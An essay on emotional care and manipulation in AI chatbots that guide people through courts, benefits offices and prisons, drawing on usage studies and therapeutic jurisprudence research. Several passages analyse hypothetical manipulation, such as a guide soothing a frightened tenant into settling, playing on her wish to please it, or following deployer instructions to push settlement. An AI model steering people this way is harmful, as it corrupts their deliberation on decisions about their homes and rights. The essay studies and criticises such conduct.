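# Emotional care and manipulation in AI systems that guide people through institutions

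## Who turns to AI for help with an institution, and what emotional help do they ask for?

An AI guide is an AI system that helps a person deal with an institution such as a court, a benefits office, a hospital or a prison. Some guides are built only for this, such as the Alaska courts' chatbot, which answers questions about probate, the court process for distributing a dead person's estate. Others are general chatbots such as ChatGPT, which people ask about evictions as well as recipes and homework. People who need help with an institution are often frightened, grieving or angry, and many express these feelings in the same message as their question. How the guide responds to the feelings can change what they do about the problem they asked about.

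Emotional care is attention to a person's feelings that aims at their wellbeing and their ability to decide. Manipulation is influence that works by corrupting a person's deliberation. The two can use the same words. "I know this is frightening, and you don't have to go through a hearing" might steady a tenant enough to weigh her options, or it might persuade her to give up a defence that would have succeeded. Lawyers and psychologists were studying how legal procedures help or harm people's wellbeing, in a field called therapeutic jurisprudence, long before people could ask chatbots about legal problems.

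A Stanford University study found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the civil lawsuits filed in 2026 in two California counties, Santa Clara and San Francisco, excluding debt collection cases. KQED described the study in November 2026 in *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*.

### Who deploys the guide

The deployer is the organization that offers the guide and sets its instructions. Courts, charities, software companies and probation departments have different interests in what a frightened person does next, so it makes sense to sort guides by deployer before asking how kind they should be.

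Sometimes the institution itself deploys the AI. According to Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)*, the court's probate chatbot will not give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case or predict what will happen. It draws only on the court's own web pages, and the court keeps a transcript of the questions and answers. The British government's GOV.UK Chat covers far more ground, from visas to childcare. The Government Digital Service, which builds it on Anthropic's Claude models, officially launched it in the GOV.UK app in May 2026. Benefits are among the topics people ask about most, as Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports, and this chatbot does not attempt to give advice either. In the earlier pilots, more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) notes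 that some of them wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information, which the service could not offer. Both chatbots therefore decline to tell people what they should do, which is probably what a distressed person most wants to know.

Charities and legal aid bodies run guides too. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, built a virtual assistant that points victims of identity theft to help when its human advisers are off duty. An adviser reads every conversation afterwards and follows up with the person. This description comes from CJTTEC's *Chatbots in the Criminal Justice System*, an undated brief whose latest sources are from 2021, so the details may have changed.

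Users choose a general chatbot, such as ChatGPT, for themselves. Most of the evidence below concerns ChatGPT or similar systems. The company that sets the chatbot's instructions serves people with all kinds of problems and has no part in the user's dispute.

The last group of deployers has power over the user. In Travis County, Texas, the probation department uses an AI-enabled app called PARCA with people on probation for domestic violence offences. The vendor's press release, carried by EIN Presswire (2026), presents the app as a way to improve engagement and compliance. It is still unclear whether it does, and BiotechHunter's *PARCA (a Digital Tool) to Improve Justice and Health* lists a trial with 50 participants in Travis and Dallas counties that runs until May 2027. In Louisiana, according to CJTTEC's brief, the probation department's older and much simpler chatbot sent people a weekly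 text, "Are you ok?" Anyone who answered no received a phone number to call, and the system notified their probation officer. This may well have got help to people quickly, but it also meant that they couldn't tell the chatbot they were struggling without their probation officer being told.

Nova, a chatbot for people in prison, doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. CJ Jones, a technology analyst, built it so that his father, who is in a Missouri state prison, could look things up for himself. Prisoners use it through the commercial phone and messaging system on their tablets, but Jones's company runs it, not the prison. In The Marshall Project's *My Dad Is in Prison. Here’s Why I Built an AI Chatbot* (2026), Jones stressed that nobody should rely on it for legal or medical advice. A prisoner at another Missouri facility first saw it advertised in the law library.

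### What people ask for

The best figures on how many people use chatbots this way come from *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, a British study by the legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. From December 2025 to January 2026, they surveyed 3,287 people through Prolific, an online research panel, with quotas to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity. Of the 1,428 who had had a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help with it. The share was 26% among people aged 18 to 24 and 10% among those aged 55 to 64, although the younger group had no more legal problems than other age groups. The panel excludes people who are offline, so the true national share is probably somewhat lower.

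The researchers then asked the 233 to share their conversations, with identifying details removed, and 77 did. Most of what they shared was predictable, such as questions about rights, requests for complaint letters, and a solicitor's email pasted in for translation into "normal person language". But many of the conversations contain requests for comfort, and JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) reproduces a few. One person, worried about being sacked, felt "a little lost and powerless". Another asked the chatbot to explain what happens in court because "I'm scared about the process". Some people asked outright whether "emotional support" was available. Someone being pursued by a bailiff for council tax on a home they had left months before wanted a script to read out on the phone. A person considering a medical negligence claim asked whether the chatbot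 agreed with their view of what had happened.

These requests call for different kinds of help. For the person scared of court, most of the comfort comes from an accurate account of the hearing. The script for the bailiff is practical help that also calms. The negligence question is harder because the person is asking for agreement, and the soothing answer may not be the correct one. JUSTICE also cites evidence that training chatbots to be friendly makes them more prone to error, so people who seek comfort and legal help together may get worse advice.

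The study doesn't establish how common emotional requests are. JUSTICE write of "many" conversations but give no count, and the 77 people chose which chats to share. The sample may understate distress if people were less willing to share raw, emotional messages than complaint letters. It could also overstate distress if they picked their most dramatic exchanges. The study doesn't assess the quality of the chatbots' replies.

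Only 6% of the chatbot users in this sample relied on AI alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources of help, compared with 1.9 for everyone else with a dispute. They were less likely than non-users to have consulted a solicitor (33.9% against 44.6%) but somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice, the British advice charity, or to a legal helpline. They were also younger, more often male and more often in work.

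In a second study, *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) searched six Reddit forums, three about law and three about AI tools, for posts from January 2023 to January 2026. A keyword search returned 10,289 posts. They kept the 153 that were first-person accounts of using AI on the writer's own real legal matter, and coded by hand what the AI had been used for. Drafting was the most common use, appearing in 118 accounts. Emotional support appeared in 18 (11.8%).

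One of those came from a person facing eviction. ChatGPT had wrongly counted caregiver grants as income, a mistake that could do real damage in a housing case. It had also stored a reminder to contact a pro bono law firm and brought it up in every later session. In situations involving domestic violence, AI supported other users by helping them write "emotionally neutral, legally useful messages".

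The gap between JUSTICE's "many" and Owens and colleagues' 11.8% is smaller than it looks. JUSTICE's researchers read private conversations, while Owens and colleagues read posts written for strangers. Someone posting that a lawyer-like letter made their landlord back down may not mention how they felt the night before. Neither source gives a rate that we can apply to users in general.

In the Reddit accounts, only 17.3% of writers reported verifying the AI's advice against another model, an authoritative source or a professional. Separately, in 30 of the 153 threads (19.6%), the writer asked the forum about the advice while the answers could still affect what they did. Most accounts include neither kind of checking. Some of those writers surely checked without mentioning it, so Owens and colleagues treat the share who reported neither as an upper limit on unchecked reliance.

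The paper is less careful about why people don't check AI advice. Its abstract says that people act on the advice based on its "lawyer-like form and emotional reassurance alone", but the paper later concedes that its data cannot establish whether reassurance reduces scrutiny. That concession is right, because people who don't mention checking in their posts usually don't explain why they didn't check. Comfort may plausibly make people less cautious, but testing this would take an experiment.

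### Shame, and the case for asking a machine

*AI and access to justice* (Long and Palmer, 2024) argues that a machine is a better first listener than a person for some legal problems. The paper splits the pursuit of justice into two stages. In the first, a person finds out whether she has a claim, how strong it is and what pursuing it would cost. In the second, she hires a lawyer and goes to court. Shame can stop her at the first stage, because asking means telling another person something she feels judged for. People tend not to feel judged by AI, so a reliable AI adviser would let her learn her position in private before she decides whether the second stage is worth the exposure.

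Long and Palmer give three cases in which asking another person for help is hard. Victims of partner violence often avoid seeking help because of the stigma, and the process of getting a protection order can itself be shaming. In some communities a "good sister" gives up her inheritance to her brothers, so even asking what the law entitles her to looks disloyal. Victims of fraud rarely come forward because they feel foolish. More money for human lawyers wouldn't solve these problems, because the difficulty is having to ask a person. This is the strong part of the argument, and it is why they think AI can do something here that a bigger legal aid budget can't.

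Some testimony supports them. In *Sympathy for the Robots*, Adler (2026) relays an account from a New York practitioner of restorative justice, which brings together people harmed by a crime and those responsible. She says survivors of sexual violence often come to her after days or weeks of talking to a chatbot. They do so out of shame or stigma, because they have no access to anyone else, or because they distrust the human services on offer. Jeshua Noel, the prisoner who saw Nova advertised in the law library, wrote for Prison Journalism Project about trying it. He asked it how to stop bottling up his feelings, which is hard to discuss in prison because, as the saying goes, "there are no secrets in the joint". He found the advice generic but helpful, and he valued having someone listen "without judgment" even more. He then asked about bankruptcy, which scared and confused him, but his ten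 free minutes ran out while Nova was mid-sentence.

One possible weakness in the argument is that people may stop at the first stage. Adler cites a 2026 poll by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research body, in which 58% of those who had asked AI about mental health did not follow up with a human provider, and concludes that AI is replacing human help rather than leading people to it. In JUSTICE's survey on legal disputes, by contrast, nearly everyone who used a chatbot used something else as well. Both findings can be true, since one concerns mental health and the other mostly consumer, housing and employment problems. But the survivors and defrauded pensioners whom Long and Palmer's argument would cover may resemble the people in the health poll more than those in the JUSTICE survey.

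Long and Palmer's argument also depends on privacy. Following earlier writers, they define shame as a response to being seen and judged by others, who may be present, possible or imagined. By that definition, a possible reader is enough to bring the shame back. Alaska's court keeps transcripts, and Louisiana's check-in went straight to the probation officer. Center for Justice Innovation's *The Good-Enough Therapy Bot*, on chatbots in prisons and probation, treats whether the user "knows who else is listening" as a central question. Long and Palmer also assume that the adviser is publicly funded and reliable, and they acknowledge that they were describing a system they expected soon, not one that existed.

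### A tenant with a settlement offer

An invented case will help keep the later arguments concrete. A tenant owes her landlord $2,400 in rent. He has started eviction proceedings but offers to settle. She can accept, or contest the case at a hearing, where she has a 40% chance of winning.

| Her choice | Her home | What she pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the settlement | She leaves within 14 days | $1,200 |
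| Contest and win (40%) | She stays | $600 |
| Contest and lose (60%) | She leaves | $2,700 |

In this example, the figures are right and the guide has all of them. The guide could be the court's own chatbot, one run by a tenants' charity, or ChatGPT on her phone. She types in the terms of the offer, asks what she should do, and adds that she is terrified.

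## What does therapeutic jurisprudence say about law and wellbeing?

A good answer to the tenant has to address both the landlord's offer and her fear. Judges, clerks and lawyers have always met frightened people, and since the late 1980s scholars of therapeutic jurisprudence have debated how far an official should go in looking after their feelings.

### From patients' rights to patients' wellbeing

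Two American law professors, David Wexler and Bruce Winick, founded therapeutic jurisprudence. They met in 1975, when Wexler spent a sabbatical in Miami in the office next to Winick's. Both taught mental health law, which covers matters such as when a court may send someone to a psychiatric hospital and when a patient may refuse medication. In 1987 Wexler proposed the name "juridical psychotherapy" to a conference audience, which didn't like it, and he then suggested "therapeutic jurisprudence". This history comes from *Therapeutic Jurisprudence* (Yamada, 2021). Yamada is a self-described insider who once chaired the field's international society.

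Before therapeutic jurisprudence, mental health law was mostly about rights. In 1971 the lawyer Bruce Ennis argued that people facing commitment to a hospital should get at least as much protection as criminal defendants, and for a while the courts seemed to agree. In *Therapeutic Jurisprudence as a New Approach to Mental Health Law Policy Analysis*, Wexler and Winick (1991) judged that this approach, based on constitutional rights, was crumbling. They proposed asking whether a legal rule or practice does people any psychological good.

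The central claim of therapeutic jurisprudence is that the law affects people's mental health whether or not anybody intends it to. Rules, procedures, and the conduct of judges and lawyers all have such effects. For a tenant facing eviction, these might be the number of days she has to leave, a hearing before a judge, and the judge's willingness to explain things in words she understands. Researchers can measure and compare how people fare under different arrangements.

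In *Parham v. J.R.* (1979), the US Supreme Court held that parents could commit a child to a mental hospital without a formal court hearing. Chief Justice Warren Burger worried that a hearing would strain the family and hinder the treatment. Critics replied that the hearing itself could do the child good. Both sides were predicting psychological effects, and Wexler and Winick wanted researchers to test such predictions.

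They also saw that the result may depend on when researchers measure it. Moving patients from a hospital into the community can look harmful at first, because the move is upsetting, and beneficial once the patients have settled in. Similarly, accepting the offer would probably end the tenant's fear tonight, but how she feels in six months will depend on where she is living and what she gave up.

Wexler and Winick argued that a law shouldn't change just because it makes people miserable, any more than it should change just because an economist finds it inefficient. Somebody still has to weigh patients' autonomy, constitutional rights and public safety. They wrote that therapeutic jurisprudence is "neither a surrogate for paternalism nor an excuse for coercion", a claim critics have disputed ever since.

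### The law's design and its application

In later work Wexler separated the design of the law from the way people apply it. He compared the legal structure to a bottle and the practices of judges and lawyers to the wine. A statute that gives tenants a hearing is part of the bottle. A judge who asks the tenant what happened and checks that she has understood the ruling improves the wine without any change to the statute. A reformer therefore first checks whether the existing code leaves room for better practice, in which case training may be enough. Otherwise the legislature has to act.

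An AI guide belongs mostly on the application side. It can't give the tenant more than 14 days or cancel her arrears, but it can affect how the process feels to her and what she does next, as a clerk or a duty lawyer would. It is an unusual legal actor because its deployer fixes much of its conduct in advance. A deployer who instructs the guide to stress the benefits of settling affects every tenant who asks, while a judge who nudges people towards settlement affects only those in one courtroom. The instruction therefore works more like a rule than like a clerk's manner, and it deserves the same scrutiny as a rule even though no legislature has voted on it.

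### Winick on choice and coercion

Making the decision may itself be good for the tenant. Winick (1997) made this argument about psychiatric patients in *Coercion and Mental Health Treatment*. A patient who agrees to a treatment has set a goal, and people who set explicit goals are more likely to reach them. Agreeing also leads the patient to expect success, which raises confidence and effort. Patients who are forced into treatment tend to resent it and put less effort into it. If other people keep making their decisions, they may get worse at deciding and come to feel helpless, which works against the hospital's aim of discharging them.

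Winick acknowledged that the evidence was limited. The theory came largely from studies of people without serious mental illness, and he wondered whether it would hold for someone who was hallucinating. The evidence for coercion was no better. One extensive review found no persuasive evidence that forced psychotherapy or medication worked for committed patients. Studies of compulsory treatment outside hospital were more favourable, but they had small samples and no control groups.

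The theory may suit the tenant better than it suits Winick's patients, since she is frightened but not ill. Both of her options also take effort. Contesting means gathering evidence and turning up, while settling means finding $1,200 and somewhere to live within 14 days. She will probably manage either one better if she feels that she chose it.

Nobody else has the information to choose for her, either. If she contests, she will pay $1,860 on average (40% of $600 plus 60% of $2,700). That is $660 more than the settlement, for a 40% chance of keeping her home. Going by averages alone, contesting makes sense if staying is worth more than $1,650 to her, because 40% of $1,650 is $660. A guide can do this sum, but only she can judge what the home is worth to her, how badly a $2,700 bill would hurt and how much she dreads the hearing. Winick's approach counts that dread as a real harm.

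Winick's broad idea of coercion includes losing control over one's own decision through another person's "threats, pressure, persuasion, manipulation, or deception", and it comes in degrees. American courts use a narrower idea. In *Brady v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a guilty plea from a man who said he had entered it to avoid a possible death sentence. As Winick reads such cases, an offer is coercive when refusing it would leave the person worse off than she has a right to be, as when a prosecutor offers to drop a baseless charge. By this test, the landlord's offer is coercive if he made up the debt, but not if the tenant owes the $2,400 and he has grounds to evict her. Winick adds that a lawyer's advice and a judge's questions in open court ease the pressure of plea bargaining. But the tenant may have no lawyer, and the guide may be the only adviser she consults before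 she signs.

For AI guides, the most important research in Winick's article is about what makes people feel coerced. The MacArthur Research Network, an American group studying mental health and the law, examined the attitudes of patients entering psychiatric hospitals. Many involuntary patients thought they had come voluntarily, and many voluntary patients felt coerced. Threats and force were associated with a strong feeling of coercion, while persuasion and inducements did not increase it. Patients felt much less coerced if they believed that staff cared about them, treated them with respect, didn't deceive them and took their opinions seriously.

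Courtesy and attention, then, take little effort and may spare people distress. But a person who reports feeling free may not have been free. Patients' answers would not have revealed a deception they never discovered. Winick recognised part of this problem when he noted that people whom the law would regard as coerced can mistakenly believe they weren't, and that people who don't feel coerced are unlikely to complain. A deployer who relied on a satisfaction survey would miss the most successful manipulation, because users wouldn't have noticed it.

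### Voice, validation and voluntary participation

Amy Ronner, another American law professor, summarized much of this thinking as voice, validation and voluntary participation. Voice, a term from psychologists' experiments on fair procedures, is the chance to tell one's side to someone who considers it. Validation is the sense that the listener has taken the story seriously. She argued that voice and validation together make people feel they are participating voluntarily, so the process feels less coercive and they are more at peace with the result.

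The tenant can tell the guide as much as she likes, but the guide won't decide her case. To have a voice, she needs the judge, or at least the landlord, to hear her. The guide can help by turning her account into a short statement for the hearing. It should also tell her that if she settles, a judge may never hear that statement.

A guide validates a tenant by taking what she says seriously, which requires more than a sentence about how hard her situation must be. If she mentions a broken boiler, the guide will ask when she reported it and explain whether it helps her defence. It can take her seriously without agreeing with her, for example by telling her kindly that her defence is weaker than she thinks.

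Her participation is voluntary only if she knows that she can refuse the offer, what happens if she does, and how long she has to decide. "You don't have to go through a hearing" is true, but it leaves out that she is entitled to one.

The weakness of Ronner's trio is that it describes what litigants feel. In a courtroom, litigants who feel heard often have been heard, because the judge who listens also decides the case. A chatbot can make a tenant feel heard even when nobody with power over her case has heard her. A deployer who wants to follow Ronner would need to check whether the tenant's account reached someone who could act on it, as well as whether she felt better.

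### The charge of paternalism

In *Paternalism and the Unrealized Promise of Essays in Therapeutic Jurisprudence*, Petrila (1993) objected that Wexler and Winick never asked who decides what counts as therapeutic. He read them as leaving that decision to researchers and lawyers, while patients would live with the results.

Petrila, who ran a university department of mental health law and policy, cited evidence that professionals and patients see patients' needs differently. In a study of 286 people in community treatment, professionals named "client resistance" as the biggest barrier to using services, whereas all the clients named money. In another study, three-quarters of hospital staff thought their patients needed highly structured housing, but only a quarter of the patients wanted it. He also cited research on four state hospitals in Chicago, where staff were under pressure to avoid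 court hearings. Some staff got people to sign in as "voluntary" patients by falsely telling them that the hospital would otherwise hold them longer.

Petrila picked out a passage in which Wexler suggested that a lawyer might ask a client whether pursuing a grievance "is in actuality an attempt to resist therapy", though Wexler added that somebody should examine the ethics of this role first. If an AI guide asked the tenant whether her wish to contest the eviction was really a way of avoiding change, it would be using the language of care to talk her out of a defence with a 40% chance of success.

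Wexler and Winick (1993), in *Patients, Professionals, and the Path of Therapeutic Jurisprudence*, replied that Petrila had misread them. They wrote that their work did not exclude patients, and that researchers in the field had interviewed patients and jurors and listened to victims of sexual violence. They described therapeutic jurisprudence as only a "lens" for seeing the law's psychological effects, and said lawmakers would decide what to do about those effects.

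They also defended Winick's proposal that the law should be fairly quick to treat patients as competent when they agree with their doctor. If the law refused to accept a confused patient's "yes", a formal inquiry would follow and almost always end in the treatment the doctor had wanted anyway. The patient would learn that her opinion didn't count.

The reply is convincing about their intentions, and the point about formal inquiries is a good one. But interviewing people about a procedure is different from letting them decide what a good result would be. Winick's proposal also makes it easier for a patient to agree with the doctor than to disagree. An AI guide could easily do the same. It might tell the tenant that settling sounds sensible, but ask whether she has thought about the stress if she says she will fight. A fair guide would question both choices equally hard.

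### Five dilemmas, and the meaning of "therapeutic"

Christopher Slobogin, a friendlier critic, set out five dilemmas for the field in 1995. In Yamada's summary, they come to these questions:

- Does therapeutic jurisprudence differ from other schools of thought that want the law to improve people's lives?
- Can anyone define "therapeutic" in a meaningful way?
- Is the social science too uncertain to support the field's proposals?
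- How should the law handle a proposal that would benefit only some of the people it affects?
- When and how should lawmakers balance a therapeutic proposal against constitutional rights and other policies?

For someone building a guide, the uncertainty of the science matters more than whether the field is distinct, and Winick's own account of the evidence on coercion supports Slobogin about that uncertainty. AI changes the problem of helping only some people, because a court usually has to apply one rule to everybody, while a chatbot can comfort a tenant who wants comfort and give another only the figures. But two tenants with the same offer might then get different impressions of their chances without knowing it.

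Wexler and Winick had already replied to Petrila that the field has no tight definition of "therapeutic" and shouldn't have one. Leaving the word open lets scholars explore it in different settings. That is reasonable for a research programme, where people can try several measures and compare them.

A deployer has to be more specific about wellbeing, because developers need something to test the guide against. They could measure the tenant's relief at the end of the chat, her anxiety on the day of the hearing, her understanding of the two options, or whether she has a stable home a year later. The same conversation could do well on one measure and badly on another. Relief at the end of the chat is the easiest to measure, but a guide could score well on it by soothing her into a settlement. The developers could follow Winick and count her ability to decide as part of her wellbeing. That would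 only partly solve the problem, since a person can decide well and still feel dreadful.

### Do therapeutic aims give way to due process?

Defenders of therapeutic jurisprudence usually respond to worries about rights by saying that therapeutic aims don't override due process, the legal guarantee of fair procedure. In a 1997 definition of the field that Yamada quotes, Winick calls for reducing the law's psychological harms "without subordinating due process and other justice values".

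This gives a clear answer in some conflicts. A court's chatbot may not hide a tenant's right to a hearing just because learning about it would upset her. Petrila discusses another example from Wexler and Winick. American courts forbid the execution of a prisoner who is too mentally ill to understand why the state is killing him, and they accepted that ban even if its therapeutic effects turned out to be bad. Petrila complained that Wexler and Winick justified such exceptions with vague "normative principles" and gave few criteria for finding others.

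The tenant's case is harder to resolve this way, because due process makes a hearing available to her but she has to decide whether to use it. She may lawfully give up her right to the hearing by settling, so a guide that gently steered her towards the settlement might break no rule of due process.

Perhaps "other justice values" would protect her, if autonomy is one of them. Then somebody has to say what autonomy requires, which philosophers dispute, and how much it weighs against her distress. Robert Schopp, who helped build the field, conceded in 1993 that the most effective treatment and the strict protection of liberty will sometimes conflict. In *Therapeutic Jurisprudence, Coercive Interventions, and Human Dignity*, Schopp (2016) was still calling for an analysis of the values that the field promises not to violate.

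The founders' own statements also differ. In 1991, Wexler and Winick denied that therapeutic considerations trump others and called for weighing values, with no set winner. They added that their approach "does not resolve this dispute" over whether other things are equal. Winick's later definition looks more like a fixed rule that justice values come first.

Suppose the guide could calm the tenant by waiting until tomorrow to tell her that she has a 40% chance of winning. Severe enough distress might justify the delay if designers weigh her wellbeing against her informed choice, but not if they treat informed choice as a fixed limit. Therapeutic jurisprudence can help designers predict how she will feel in each case, but they will need to use professional ethics or the law to decide which rule to follow.

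### Judges and lawyers as therapists

These disputes are sharpest over problem-solving courts, such as drug courts and mental health courts, where judges oversee treatment as an alternative to ordinary punishment. Peggy Hora, a Californian judge who presided over a drug court from 1998 to 2005, did much to establish these courts. Ginger Lerner-Wren became the first judge of the first American mental health court, which opened in Broward County, Florida, in 1997. In a book that Yamada quotes, she describes wanting her court to feel "welcoming and hopeful" and explaining psychiatric rehabilitation in simple terms.

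But this warmth comes from someone with power over the defendant. *Care and Control in Collaborative Courts*, an ethnographic study of such courts, describes intensive monitoring and a mixture of praise and sanctions. It warns that the judges' discretion blurs the line between "voluntary support and coercive leverage". In a published exchange with Winick in 2005, the disability rights lawyer Susan Stefan objected that mental health courts segregate people with psychiatric disabilities, most of them poor, and give judges extraordinary leeway. Winick defended the courts as a humane way to divert people with untreated mental illness from the criminal justice system.

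In a similar argument about defence lawyers, Wexler proposed that they should attend to a client's rehabilitation at every stage, from before the trial until after release. Quinn replied in *An RSVP to Professor Wexler's Warm Therapeutic Jurisprudence Invitation* that such a lawyer "may be overly paternalistic". Yamada reports that Quinn also feared the role would undermine the lawyer's duty to fight hard for the client, known as zealous advocacy. Wexler answered that they agreed more than Quinn supposed, but she repeated her concerns.

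Stefan's and Quinn's objections apply to different kinds of AI guide. A probation department's app, like the one in Travis County, is closer to the judge, because the department can punish the user. A charity's guide is closer to the defence lawyer. It can't punish the tenant, but in trying to spare her stress it might give her less help with the fight she wants.

### Online courts and AI

Therapeutic jurisprudence doesn't yet seem to have an established view of online courts or AI. Yamada's 2021 survey has headings for thirteen areas the field has spread into, including family law, military law, and trusts and estates, but none for online courts or AI.

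Some people who work with problem-solving courts have begun to write about chatbots, mainly as a danger to treatment. Brian MacKenzie is a retired judge at the Justice Speakers Institute, which trains judges. In *AI in Treatment Courts* (2025), he reports that people in treatment courts are using chatbots in place of therapy because they find them nonjudgmental, always available and less intimidating than a clinician.

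He wants courts to require treatment by humans and to explain that a chatbot can't assess anyone's safety or intervene in a crisis. He argues that people with a history of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or severe mental illness should not use AI for emotional support. He asserts that every credible professional body that has reviewed the issue agrees with him, but he names none. His caution about suicidal users is still sensible.

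His advice on disclosure is harder to accept. He wants the court's team to discuss any AI use in its meetings, record it in treatment plans and treat growing reliance as clinically relevant. A therapist would have good reason to ask about this. But the team usually includes the judge, so a participant who turned to a chatbot to avoid being judged would have to explain his use to the judge. He might stop using it or hide his use. Winick cited studies in which fear of involuntary hospitalization had kept patients away from treatment they thought they needed. Fear of the court's team could similarly limit what people are willing to tell a chatbot.

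## Do people fare better when a procedure hears and respects them?

Ronner took the idea of voice from psychologists, who have studied procedural justice, the fairness of how someone reaches a decision rather than of the result, since the 1970s. Researchers have repeatedly found that people who can tell their side to a polite official rate the procedure as fairer, often even when they lose. It is much less certain that these people are better off afterwards or that they act differently. Nearly all of the research is also about officials with power over the person, such as judges, doctors and police officers, while the tenant's guide has no such power.

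### Two explanations for the value of voice

John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, offered the first explanation in *Procedural Justice* (1975). They separated control over a decision from control over the process, meaning control over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. A tenant who goes to court hands the decision to a judge but keeps some control over the process. Thibaut and Walker thought people value this control because it lets them indirectly influence the result.

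Allan Lind and Tom Tyler gave a different explanation in *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice* (1988). They argued that people learn their standing in a group from how its authorities treat them. A judge who listens to the tenant shows her that she counts as a full member of the community. If they are right, being heard should matter to her even when it can't change the result. In a review of research on fairness at work, Cropanzano et al. (2001) call these two explanations the instrumental and relational models, and add a "moral virtues" model.

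Suppose the tenant tells an AI guide about her broken boiler. If voice matters because it brings influence, this does her little good unless the judge or the landlord also hears about the boiler. If voice matters because it shows standing, the effect depends largely on whom the guide seems to represent. A dismissive reply from the court's own chatbot might well feel like a dismissal by the court, but it is hard to see how she could learn anything about her standing with the court from ChatGPT's reply.

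Tyler's later work describes four elements of fair treatment:

- **Voice** is the chance to be heard, as in Ronner's trio.
- **Neutrality** means that the decision-maker applies the same rules to everyone, relies on facts and explains the decision openly.
- **Respect** means courtesy, and taking the person's rights seriously.
- **Trustworthy motives** are a sincere wish to do right by the person, as far as she can judge.

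*Procedural justice and legal compliance* (Nagin and Telep, 2020) says that definitions of procedural justice vary but all include respect, neutrality and a chance to explain oneself. Trustworthy motives are not on that shared list, and they are the hardest element to transfer to an AI guide. A tenant using the guide can see whether it is polite, but she can't see its instructions. She needs to judge the deployer's motives, and she may not know who the deployer is.

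### Speaking after the decision

In 1990 Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, an experiment that tested the two explanations against each other. The experimenter set a goal for 179 undergraduates working on a task. Some students gave their views before the goal was set. Others gave theirs after hearing the goal, when it was too late to change it. The rest had no chance to give their views. The students then rated how fair the procedure had been.

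Students who spoke before the decision gave the highest fairness ratings, those who spoke after it came next, and those who had no say gave the lowest. Students found speaking after the decision fairer than silence even though it couldn't influence the goal, which a purely instrumental view would not predict. The higher ratings from those who spoke before the decision show that influence also mattered. How much control the students felt they had accounted for some of the benefit of voice, but not all of it.

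A student with an unwelcome goal has much less to lose than a tenant with an eviction notice, and these ratings measure only how fair the procedure felt. The experimenter who listened after the decision was made was still in charge, so any respect the students felt came from someone with authority over them. A guide has no such authority, so we can't assume that its attention would have the same effect. The experiment does show that an institution can make a settled decision feel fairer just by letting people talk, and institutions could easily misuse this.

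### Feeling coerced into hospital

The psychiatric patients in the MacArthur research, which Winick used in his argument about choice, had much more at stake. To measure perceived coercion, the researchers gave patients five statements to mark as true or false. These were roughly that the patient had felt free to do what she wanted about coming to the hospital, had chosen to come, had thought of it herself, had a lot of control over whether she came, and had more influence over that than anyone else. Each "false" scored one point, for a total between 0 and 5. There was also an interview version with similar questions. Patients also answered questions about procedural justice, such as how seriously people had taken what they said and how much chance they had to say everything they wanted.

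Lidz, Hoge and colleagues (1995), in *Perceived coercion in mental hospital admission*, interviewed 157 patients, 42% of them involuntary, within 48 hours of admission to two hospitals, one in Virginia and one in Pennsylvania. Legal status and procedural justice were most closely associated with perceived coercion, and threats and force were also related to it. But only procedural justice was related to it at both hospitals, and among both voluntary and involuntary patients. Cascardi and Poythress, in *Correlates of Perceived Coercion during Psychiatric Hospital Admission*, found the same three associations in patients who were all initially detained involuntarily.

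The mismatch Winick noted between patients' legal status and whether they feel coerced is common. According to a 2012 review cited in *Exploring Patients’ Feeling of Being Coerced During Psychiatric Hospital Admission*, about 25% of legally detained patients did not feel coerced, and about 25% of voluntary patients did.

In these studies, the same patient reports both the coercion and the unfairness, so someone who is furious about being in hospital may rate both badly, whatever the staff did. The MacArthur team addressed part of this problem in a later analysis of 171 admissions. Coders compared the patient's account with the medical records and the accounts of the clinician and other people involved to work out what had most probably happened. The results confirmed the contrast Winick had reported between persuasion and force or threats, and showed that orders were also associated with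 feeling coerced. A model based on these pressures and the patients' race explained 43% of the variation in perceived coercion. The team thought procedural justice might explain some of the rest, but had no independent check on that.

The coders defined persuasion to include both reasoning with the patient and appealing to the patient's wish to please the persuader. An AI guide that talked the tenant into settling by playing on her wish to please it would therefore count as persuading her, and she would probably not report feeling coerced.

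A good result doesn't seem to remove the feeling of having been coerced. In *Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (1999), the MacArthur researchers interviewed 433 patients at admission and 270 of them again some weeks after discharge. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they didn't need to be in hospital, 33 now thought they had needed it. But patients on average reported as much coercion as before and showed little sign of gratitude. Among those who had first denied needing hospital, patients who hadn't felt coerced were more likely to change their minds (13 of 18) than those who had (20 of 45).

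These numbers are small, and patients who felt less coerced may have been less opposed to hospital in the first place. Still, the finding is a reason to be wary of pushing the tenant towards a settlement in the belief that she'll be grateful next year. By then she might agree that settling was right and still resent being pushed into it.

### Wellbeing and behaviour

Feeling coerced is unpleasant, so sparing people that feeling is worth something in itself. The evidence for longer-term benefits to wellbeing is thin and mixed. *Perceived Coercion at Hospital Admission and Adherence to Mental Health Treatment* (Rain, Williams and colleagues, 2003) cites two small studies with conflicting results. In one, with 123 patients, people who had felt highly coerced functioned about as well as the others and saw similar benefits in their stay. In the other, with 59 patients, those who felt coerced were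 less likely to improve. Neither result would show whether feeling coerced affects recovery, since people who are more seriously ill may both feel more coerced and recover more slowly.

Winick's theory also predicts that patients who feel coerced will put less effort into treatment. Rain and colleagues tested something close to this with 825 patients from three American cities, interviewing them every ten weeks for a year after discharge. They counted patients as keeping up with treatment if they attended at least 75% of their prescribed sessions, and also asked about medication. Patients with high coercion scores did no worse than the others at any of the five follow-ups.

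This is fairly strong evidence against a simple link between feeling coerced and dropping out of treatment, at least in this group. The main weakness is that patients reported their own attendance and medication use, and some may have exaggerated. Rain and colleagues also noted that a null result on adherence doesn't settle the moral question of whether people have a right to decide for themselves.

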